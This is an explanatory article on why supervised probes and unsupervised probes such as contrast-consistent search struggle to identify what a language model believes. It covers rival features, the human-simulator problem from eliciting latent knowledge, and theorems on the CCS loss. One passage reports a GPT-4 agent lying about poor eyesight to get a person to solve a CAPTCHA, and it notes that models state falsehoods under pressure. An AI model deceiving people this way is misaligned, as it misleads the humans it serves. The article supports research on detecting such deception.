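# Why supervised and unsupervised probes struggle to identify what a language model believes

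## How the two kinds of probe are built

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the sentence. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to build probes that predict whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Supervised probes learn from statements that people have already labelled true or false. Unsupervised probes learn without such labels, either from the logical relation between a statement and its negation or from whatever pattern stands out in the activations. Both kinds can often sort true statements from false ones much better than chance. That accuracy doesn't show that either kind has found what the model believes, and one reason is how researchers build the probes.

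### Why not simply ask the model?

A model's text can be false for reasons that have little to do with what the model has stored. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a model produces a sentence one word at a time and cannot take a word back. A bad start may therefore make the sentence hard to finish truthfully. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrongly called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

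Role-play is another source of false text. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an aether carries light. The model stayed in character on 98% of questions about its identity. They also scored statements with a probe, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The training raised the scores of outdated claims by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that such a probe may track something close to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

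Some false text from language models looks like lying. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite an agent running on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming poor eyesight, just after noting in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that factual accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), but larger scale did not stop models from stating intentional falsehoods under pressure. Asking a model directly about its beliefs doesn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, observe that the model only has to give an answer that suits its training, and it probably will not consult its own internal state to do so.

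Whether a statement is true, whether a model believes it, and whether a dataset labels it true are three separate questions. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels as true the claim that humans have five senses. Levinstein and Herrmann object that this is not unambiguously true, and a given model may or may not believe it. Belief is the hardest of the three to define. *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers working tests instead of a general definition. Under one of them, a model believes a statement if it predicts a training corpus well and could not have done so without absorbing the statement. Whether a signal in the activations could ever count as a belief is a large, separate question.

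### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In "The earth is round", an example from Levinstein and Herrmann, the tokens are "The", "earth", "is" and "round". The model turns each token into a list of numbers of fixed length and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, using the lists from the layer below for that token and the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. OPT-6.7b, the Facebook model that Azaria and Mitchell studied first, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The model uses the top layer's activation for "round" to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

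In models of the GPT and LLaMA type, the activation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation for "The" can't carry information about the later word "round". If the model forms some judgement of the whole sentence, the natural place to look for it is therefore the last word or the full stop after it. Probe builders choose the layer more by trial. The lower layers probably deal with low-level features of the wording, and the top layer is used to predict the next token, so probes often work best on the layers in between.

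### Probes that learn from labels

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most subjects, they used a table of facts, writing a true statement from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and making it false by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, ChatGPT supplied well-known facts and their opposites, two people checked them, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either checker questioned.

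They then ran each statement through OPT-6.7b, recorded the activation at a chosen layer, and trained a small feedforward network to predict the label from it. The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained only this network and left OPT unchanged. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, then repeated this for each subject in turn. This choice was important because a network that had only learned what true sentences about cities look like should get little help from that on sentences about animals.

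With activations from OPT's 20th layer, the probe labelled 71% of the held-out statements correctly on average. It did best on cities and companies (81% each) and worst on animals (61%). With the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the average was 83%. The same probe network reached only 54% with the output of BERT, an older text model, so the wording of the statements is not enough for the probe to succeed with just any model. Prompting OPT with a few solved examples also gave about 54%, but OPT was poor at answering questions of this sort, so that comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage.

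Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, when the probe was tested with the usual cutoff of 0.5 on 245 statements that OPT had generated itself. It rose as high as 71% only after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the labelled sentences to pick a much stricter cutoff, around 0.88 for the best layer. They suspected that the probe was classifying anything that sounded plausible as true.

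Most later work uses simpler probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, and scores a new statement by how far its activation lies along the resulting direction. Researchers call this a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it. Marks and Tegmark favour the difference of means because logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a linear probe, can give a direction that differs from the truth direction when another feature partly overlaps with it. Both methods are in current use. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 800 true and 800 false statements. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues,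 2026) uses a difference of means because more finely tuned probes transferred worse between answer formats.

Accuracy depends on the cutoff, as the OPT-generated sentences showed, so many studies report the AUROC instead. This is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and values near 0 mean that the probe ranks the cases in reverse. Jang and colleagues asked models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and fitted a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.815. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same probe dropped to 0.650, and on one larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. They then removed from the probe a handful of directions that shift with the instruction, and its AUROC across the main set of models recovered to 0.802. The judgement was therefore still decodable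 after the question changed, meaning that a probe could recover it from the activations, though this does not imply that the model uses it.

### Probes that learn from consistency

Labels come from people, so they include people's mistakes and are unavailable where people do not know the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does not use labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few other features inside a model to follow this pattern, so searching for a feature that does might find the one that represents truth.

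CCS begins with contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" produces the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The model processes both texts, and CCS records the activation of the last token of each.

These two activations differ in two obvious respects. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The final word is by far the easier difference to find, and it is useless. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise each half of the data separately. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation for a text, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts, the normalised activations are

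$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

Normalisation also rescales the numbers, which matters less. Afterwards, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average and no longer form two separate clusters. Normalisation removes the average effect of the final word, though not necessarily every trace of it.

A linear probe then assigns each text a number $p$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. For one pair, the loss that training tries to make small is

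$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \big[\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}\big]^2.$$

The left-hand term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term is the confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Some other outputs for the same pair show what each term does:

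| $p$ for "Yes" text | $p$ for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS needs both losses because a probe could get zero consistency loss by outputting 0.5 for everything, or zero confidence loss by outputting 0 for everything. CCS averages the sum of the two losses over all pairs, trains from ten random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, it averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85 for the cats example, so the answer is "yes".

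The rows for 0.6 and 0.99 support a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann. The loss is always lower for the more extreme answer, however unsure the model may be, so a CCS probe can at best sort statements into two groups and cannot measure degrees of belief.

The last row swaps the two answers in the first row, and the loss is the same. CCS separates answers into two groups but does not identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues labelled the groups whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so no CCS probe could score below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false. The group containing that joined statement is therefore the false one.

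Burns and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the same contrast pairs. These methods subtract the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation, which gives one list of numbers per question. One method finds the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most, and classifies each question by whether its difference is above or below zero along that direction. Another searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) looked for clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into groups around central points. None of these methods has a consistency loss. They find a feature that accounts for much of the variation in the activations, and rely on the contrast pairs to make truth such a feature.

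### The early results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models and the average over all except T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | UnifiedQA | GPT-J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, answers balanced between the two options | 80.4 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
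| CCS, trained on each dataset separately | 82.1 | 61.7 | 71.2 |
| CCS, trained on all datasets together | 84.8 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| Top principal component | 78.8 | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| Two-group clustering | 80.0 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 89.8 | 78.1 | 83.7 |

This was surprising at the time because a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers did slightly better, on average, than asking the model. CCS also transferred between datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same data. In one test on Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues set up the model DeBERTa so that its outputs should have been little use. CCS still got 93.7% right, compared with 71.6% for a method that read the outputs.

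The result closest to lie detection came from UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues put several absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the odd format, rather than the falsehoods, may have lowered the model's accuracy. The result is therefore not clear evidence that CCS found knowledge the model had but didn't use in its answers.

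The models in the table are small and old by now, but two results still matter. CCS got just 62.1% on GPT-J, the only one of the six built like the GPT and LLaMA models, while a probe trained with labels reached 78.1% on it. The top principal component also came within about a point of CCS on average. Farquhar and colleagues take this near-tie as a sign that the contrast pairs account for much of CCS's accuracy and the consistency loss perhaps for rather little.

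### The identification problem

High accuracy does not show which property a probe has found. A supervised probe has to agree with the labels, and a CCS probe has to reach a low loss, but many properties may allow it to do so. On simple, uncontroversial sentences, "it is true", "the model believes it" and "people have labelled it true" will nearly always coincide, and so may "most people believe it" or "it reads like an encyclopedia entry". A probe for any of these could pass the same test. The identification problem is that the training data and the criterion do not determine which of several properties the probe has learned. A rival feature is a property, other than the one sought, that satisfies the criterion as well or nearly as well. Sometimes the overlap is complete, as in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), where a probe fitted only to cases of compliance cannot distinguish the truth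 from the answer prescribed for the model. Marks and Tegmark suspected rival features when the probes of both Azaria and Mitchell and Burns and colleagues had trouble with new kinds of sentence, including statements containing "not". Collecting more sentences like the old ones would not have revealed the problem, because the rival features agree with truth on those too.

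## The argument against labels: many properties agree with truth on the training data

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that builders of supervised probes have much less room than it seems to solve the identification problem by choosing training statements on which truth and its rivals differ. Training pushes a probe to predict the label, and the label matches the truth only where the person who wrote it was right. The builder therefore needs statements that people can label without doubt. The model also has to be in a position to know them, but Levinstein and Herrmann regard that as the easier condition.

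Because the labels must be certain, many statements can't be used. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add string theory, the value of multivitamins and most predictions about the future. The remaining statements concern settled facts, such as capital cities and atomic numbers. Facts usually become settled because people have checked, published and taught them. The true statements in such a dataset are therefore also the ones that textbooks contain, scientists accept and anyone can look up.

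People want probes for unsettled statements, where truth, textbooks and scientific opinion may differ. But they train the probes on settled facts, such as the atomic number of scandium, where these candidate properties agree.

Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven rival properties. For eight of them, the table gives a kind of statement that would distinguish the property from truth.

| Rival property | What would separate it from truth | Could people label it correctly? |
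|---|---|---|
| True and contains no negation | A true sentence with "not" in it | Yes |
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | A true sentence in slang | Yes |
| True and commonly believed | A true but obscure fact | Yes |
| True or believed by most Westerners | A popular error that experts have corrected | Yes |
| True or asserted in textbooks | A textbook error that someone has noticed | Yes |
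| Believed by person X | A claim that X gets wrong | Yes, unless X writes the labels |
| True or ambiguous | "France is hexagonal" | No, it has no clear label |
| Accepted by the scientific community | A claim on which scientists are now wrong | No |

Some of these properties are easier to rule out than others. Levinstein and Herrmann write that a probe for any of them would have done impressively on the original datasets. But few people hold any belief about scandium, so "true and commonly believed" should already fail on some of those statements, while "found in reference works" would not. The hardest properties to rule out are those tied to the labelling itself, because if scientists are wrong about something today, a careful dataset builder who includes it will give it the wrong label.

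### Why held-out data doesn't help

A little notation makes the argument exact. For a statement $s$, let $\phi(s)$ be its activation. Let $t(s)$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let $r(s)$ be 1 if it has some rival property, such as appearing in textbooks, and 0 if it does not. Training a probe $f$ on $n$ correctly labelled statements means making this average small:

$$L_t(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\phi(s_i)),\, t(s_i)\big),$$

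where $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its label. If $t(s_i) = r(s_i)$ for every training statement, then replacing $t$ with $r$ changes nothing in the sum, and $L_t(f) = L_r(f)$ for every possible probe. The training algorithm receives the same numbers whether the builder had truth or the rival in mind, so it produces the same probe.

The probe's behaviour on other statements depends on which features the learning method favours. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights favours features that widely separate the statements labelled true from those labelled false. If the activations carry both truth and another property that agrees with it on the training data, the direction of a difference-of-means probe will probably blend the two.

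Builders normally check a probe on held-out data, which means statements they kept back from training. If these come from the same source, they hardly help. The probe's accuracy at tracking truth and its accuracy at tracking the rival can differ only on statements where the two properties differ:

$$\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_t(f) - \mathrm{acc}_r(f)\,\big| \le \Pr\big[\,t(s) \ne r(s)\,\big].$$

Suppose the two properties disagree on one statement in 1,000. The two accuracies are then at most 0.1 percentage points apart, and a held-out set of 500 statements has about a 61% chance of containing no statement on which the properties disagree. A larger set from the same source measures the accuracy more precisely but doesn't widen the gap. The test therefore has to include cases where the properties disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reaches the same conclusion using probes fitted on data where truth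 and the prescribed answer coincide.

Azaria and Mitchell's test on a held-out subject was stricter than this, but all six of their subjects consisted of settled facts. A probe that detected whether a statement is found in reference works would have generalized to the held-out subject as easily as one that detected truth.

### When some of the labels are wrong

When some labels are wrong, another property can fit them better than truth does. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 statements of general knowledge, and the labellers mark 30 false ones as true because they share popular misconceptions. The other 970 labels are correct and agree with common belief. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would score 97% on this dataset, while one that tracked common belief perfectly would score 100%.

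More data of the same quality would only make the builder more confident in the wrong probe. The gap would still be three points with 100,000 statements, and it would also appear on held-out statements from the same labellers. The kind of mistake matters more than the number. If the 30 errors were random typing errors, no general property would match them, and both probes would score about 97%. If someone found the 30 popular errors and corrected their labels, those statements would favor truth over common belief, and the probes' scores would swap.

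Real datasets contain dubious labels, such as the claim about five senses in Azaria and Mitchell's data. But a three-point advantage is small, and a simple probe might still learn to track truth if truth stood out much more clearly in the activations.

### A reporter that answers as people would

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the same problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, two years before Levinstein and Herrmann. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes early camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show later. Under some plans, the camera would show a diamond when there is none in the vault, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor may have computed that the diamond is missing while predicting the footage, but the footage alone won't reveal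 this.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter is in effect a supervised probe, though it may be far larger than a linear one. People train it on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions. Both give the same answers on the simple scenes, so they have the same loss. But if a thief tampers with the camera in a way no person could notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any mistake by the labellers during training gives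 the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

The human simulator corresponds to the property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list that is hardest to rule out, "believed by person X", where X is the labeller. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases and reject a training method if they find one plausible way it could fail, so they don't estimate how likely training is to produce a human simulator.

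*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem. Both involve an evaluator, which may be a person or any other mechanism that scores an AI system's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every optimal system reproduces the evaluator's judgement, much as common belief won in the example of the 30 popular errors. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among optimal systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. Correct labels are therefore not enough to guarantee a system that reports the truth. The theorems don't show that every probe must fail, because they concern systems trained on their answers alone, whereas the builder of a probe can also restrict its form or choose which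 activations it reads.

### Why truth is harder than cows

Image classifiers have a well-known version of this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, which may learn to rely on the background and call a cow on sand a camel. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documented real recognition systems that recognized cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach.

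To stop an image classifier from confusing cows with their usual background, builders can add photos of cows on beaches to its training data. People can label these photos reliably because they can recognize a cow in any setting. The equivalent for truth is a statement on which truth and accepted opinion differ. Builders can find such statements where experts have already corrected a popular error. But to rule out "accepted by the scientific community", they would need statements that the experts themselves are mistaken about, and nobody can yet identify those.

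### More varied data

More varied training data rules out properties that agree with truth only within a particular subject or style. Negations are easy to add, for example, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect other properties that coincide with truth to be harder to remove. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes on many datasets at once. On kinds of task absent from training, the probes beat the better of two simple baselines by an average of 5.1 percentage points. The baselines were the model's own verdict and the probability it gives to an answer.

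*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but specialised subjects seemed to have their own truth directions. Even a direction that worked on every subject might not track truth, because a property like "found in reference works" can also match truth across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to be uniform across subjects, among other things, but they don't treat uniformity as sufficient.

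Varying the data helps more when probe builders use it to test a specific alternative to truth. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether their truth probe responded to what people of a past era believed. On the probe's raw scale, claims that are true and were accepted at the time averaged +0.41. False claims that people then believed averaged −1.10, and false claims they would have rejected averaged −0.97. The probe therefore didn't score false claims higher when people of the time believed them, which is good evidence that it wasn't tracking past belief. It could still be tracking current belief, because the claims that scored well are also accepted today.

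### Simpler probes

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot carry out a long calculation. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar restriction, a penalty on complexity. This might favour a direct translator, which needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, over a human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. Their counterexample is a predictor so large, or with concepts so foreign to ours, that the dictionary becomes longer than the model of a person. They were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed, but they left that idea open.

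Preferring simple probes rules out properties that agree with truth on the training data only if the probe would have to compute them itself, not if the language model has already computed them. Keeping track of who believes what helps a model predict human writing, so it may already represent people's beliefs, and a probe could then read them without simulating anyone. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, a linear probe separated the false claims that people of an era believed from those they rejected with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost unrelated to that of the truth probe (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 0 means perpendicular). Truth and past belief were thus distinct in the activations, but a simple probe could read either one.

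The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, describes proposals to detect a human simulator by checking whether its internal computation helps predict what people will believe. But a linear probe may have little internal computation to check. A signal for truth would also help predict what people believe, because people are right about most simple things.

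### Control tasks

Researchers sometimes offer control tasks as a check on what a probe has found. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

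| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on real tags. But the network can also memorise almost any random assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about the language model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task allows it only one tag, so the best probe for that task is one that only memorises.

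Control tasks, which are still in use, can expose memorising, but they cannot distinguish between two properties when the activations contain both. If truth and textbook knowledge give the same labels, a probe for either has the same accuracy on the real task, and random labels give no reason to prefer one over the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for truth probes.

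A control can be more informative when it is designed to test one suspected rival property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when patched in elsewhere. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. The control shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

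That worked because success and failure both occurred at the same position. A builder could do the same for common belief by shuffling labels among widely believed statements, provided that some of them are known to be false. Shuffling would change nothing for "accepted by scientists", because every statement in that group would be labeled "true".

### From easy questions to hard ones

Another reply is to train on easy questions and test on harder ones whose answers the builder knows from another source. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's verdicts on whether code is correct, then judges code with faults too subtle for that engineer to notice. If a probe trained this way catches such faults, it isn't just repeating what the engineer would conclude. Researchers have run such tests on probes, with some success.

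Christiano and colleagues propose one such test, in which a person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the result, so that the labels include tricks an ordinary observer would miss. A reporter that simulates the ordinary observer now gets some answers wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks every trick a person could think of still gets them right. Better labels, including labels from people with AI assistants, rule out simulators of less informed people but cannot rule out a simulator of the best-informed labeller, because that labeller's verdicts are the training labels.

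## The argument against consistency: many properties obey the same logic as truth

CCS needs no labels, so researchers can train it on statements that nobody could label with confidence, which Levinstein and Herrmann count as its main advantage. But a probe trained without labels has to identify truth solely by the logic that truth obeys. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that we should expect the same pattern from any yes-or-no variable.

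Consistent answers can also be wrong. In one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), people judged the gender of blog authors. Their answers on the test set never contradicted one another, but only 60% were right.

### An identity that holds for every property

Levinstein and Herrmann support their objection with a fact about probability. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that a statement can have,

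$$\Pr\big(x \wedge P(x)\big) + \Pr\big(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)\big) = 1,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Either $x$ is true and has the property, or it is false or lacks the property. Exactly one of these must hold, so the probabilities add up to 1. The same goes for "true or has $P$" and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that a CCS probe might learn "true and commonly believed", or even "believed by most people", instead of truth.

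The identity is correct, but CCS makes a different comparison. For the statement "Scandium has the atomic number 21", the identity pairs "this is true and commonly believed" with "this is false or not commonly believed". CCS instead forms a contrast pair from the statement and its negation, "Scandium does not have the atomic number 21". A probe that applies one rule to both halves has to score whether each sentence is true and commonly believed. The first is true but not commonly believed, and the second is neither, so both get 0 and the consistency loss is 1.

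The table applies four rules to three statements. Each cell shows the sum of a statement's score and its negation's score, and a rule passes the consistency check if the sum is 1. Suppose most people know that cats are mammals, have no opinion about scandium, and wrongly think that bats are blind.

| Statement | True | True and commonly believed | True or commonly believed | Commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
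| Cats are mammals | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Scandium has the atomic number 21 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Bats are blind | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The argument therefore also has to assume that exactly one half of each pair has the property. "True and commonly believed" meets this condition only if the true half of every pair is commonly believed, in which case it matches truth on the training data. "Commonly believed" is a more serious rival because it meets the condition whenever people have an opinion on every question and never believe both halves, even if many of their beliefs are false, like the one about bats.

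If a probe can tell from the activations which half of a pair it has, it could also pass by using a different rule for each half, as the identity does. The simplest such probe gives 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. Normalisation blocks this for a linear probe, because no linear probe can completely separate two groups that have the same average. A probe with a hidden layer can still separate them, and in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests such probes often reached a low loss by detecting the word "not".

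### Any set of answers can have zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general result, which applies to the CCS loss itself. Let $h$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. Define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

Their first theorem is that this probe has a CCS loss of zero and that its answer to each question is $h(q)$. The proof consists of substituting the probe into the two losses:

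$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \big[\min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}\big]^2 = 0.$$

When $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$, the consistency loss is zero because its terms cancel, and the confidence loss is zero because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is 0. Both losses are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss. Averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ gives $h(q)$.

Suppose Alice thinks that grass is green, that the earth is flat and that Tripoli is not in Libya. The table gives the outputs of a probe that follows the truth and of one that follows Alice's beliefs.

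| Question | Truth: "Yes" text, "No" text | Alice: "Yes" text, "No" text | Loss for either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is grass green? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is the earth flat? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Tripoli in Libya? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The function $h$ can be any assignment of 0s and 1s to the questions, even one that represents nobody's opinion, such as 1 for questions with an odd number of letters and 0 for the rest. Three questions allow eight sets of answers, and all eight have zero loss. Most of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used had 600 training questions, which allow about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ sets of answers.

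Real probes output numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so their loss never reaches zero, but it can still be equally low for different properties. A probe that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 for each pair has a loss of 0.0001 whether it follows the truth, Alice or the number of letters.

### Reversing a probe's answers without changing its loss

A trained probe may be unsure about some questions and inconsistent on others, and Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers such probes. Given any probe and any set of answers $g$, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and gives the answers $g$. The new probe keeps the original's outputs on questions where the original already agrees with $g$, and replaces both outputs with 1 minus their value on every other question.

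To write this in symbols, let $f_p(q)$ be the original probe's answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and define

$$a \oplus b = (1 - a)\,b + (1 - b)\,a.$$

If $b$ is 0, this equals $a$, and if $b$ is 1, it equals $1 - a$. The new probe is

$$p'(x^{\pm}) = p(x^{\pm}) \oplus \big[f_p(q) \oplus g(q)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is 0 where the original answer matches $g$ and 1 where it doesn't.

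The theorem requires a small correction to the CCS loss. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. This creates an unwanted bias, since a probe that must give every text the same number has the lowest loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues' version squares the smallest of four numbers, $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.2 for the "No" text, so its answer is "yes". Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer to "no". The consistency loss is still 0.01, because the outputs add up to 1.1 before the reversal and 0.9 after it, both 0.1 away from 1. The corrected confidence loss also stays at 0.01, because it uses the same four numbers (0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8) in a different order. Any pair of outputs can be reversed this way without changing either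 loss, unless their averaged answer is exactly 0.5, in which case there is no "yes" or "no" to reverse.

A low loss by itself is therefore not evidence that a probe's answers are true, because every other set of answers has a probe with the same loss. It could be evidence of truth only if something prevented training from reaching those other probes.

### Truth and falsity are tied

The correct set of answers and its exact opposite both have zero loss, so choosing between them requires information other than the loss. Burns and colleagues chose the labelling with the higher accuracy, which meant using the correct answers for this one decision.

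That choice can make a rival feature look better than it is. Alice is right about only one of the three questions in the table, so a probe that followed her opinions perfectly would get one out of three. The builder would then swap the probe's groups and credit it with two out of three.

Burns and colleagues' label-free alternative joins statements with "and". It works only if the model can evaluate the joined statement, and even then it only distinguishes a property from its opposite. If Alice believed just one of "grass is green" and "the earth is flat", she would also reject the statement that joins them. The method would correctly find the group of statements that Alice rejects, but it would not show whether she is right.

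### Would more logic help?

CCS checks only one logical rule, and Burns and colleagues suggested adding more. A builder could require the probe's answers to follow the rules for "and", "or" and the rest of logic. This would rule out some rival properties, including "commonly believed" in certain cases. If one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A and a third believes only B, then most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B", so the majority's opinions break the rule for "and".

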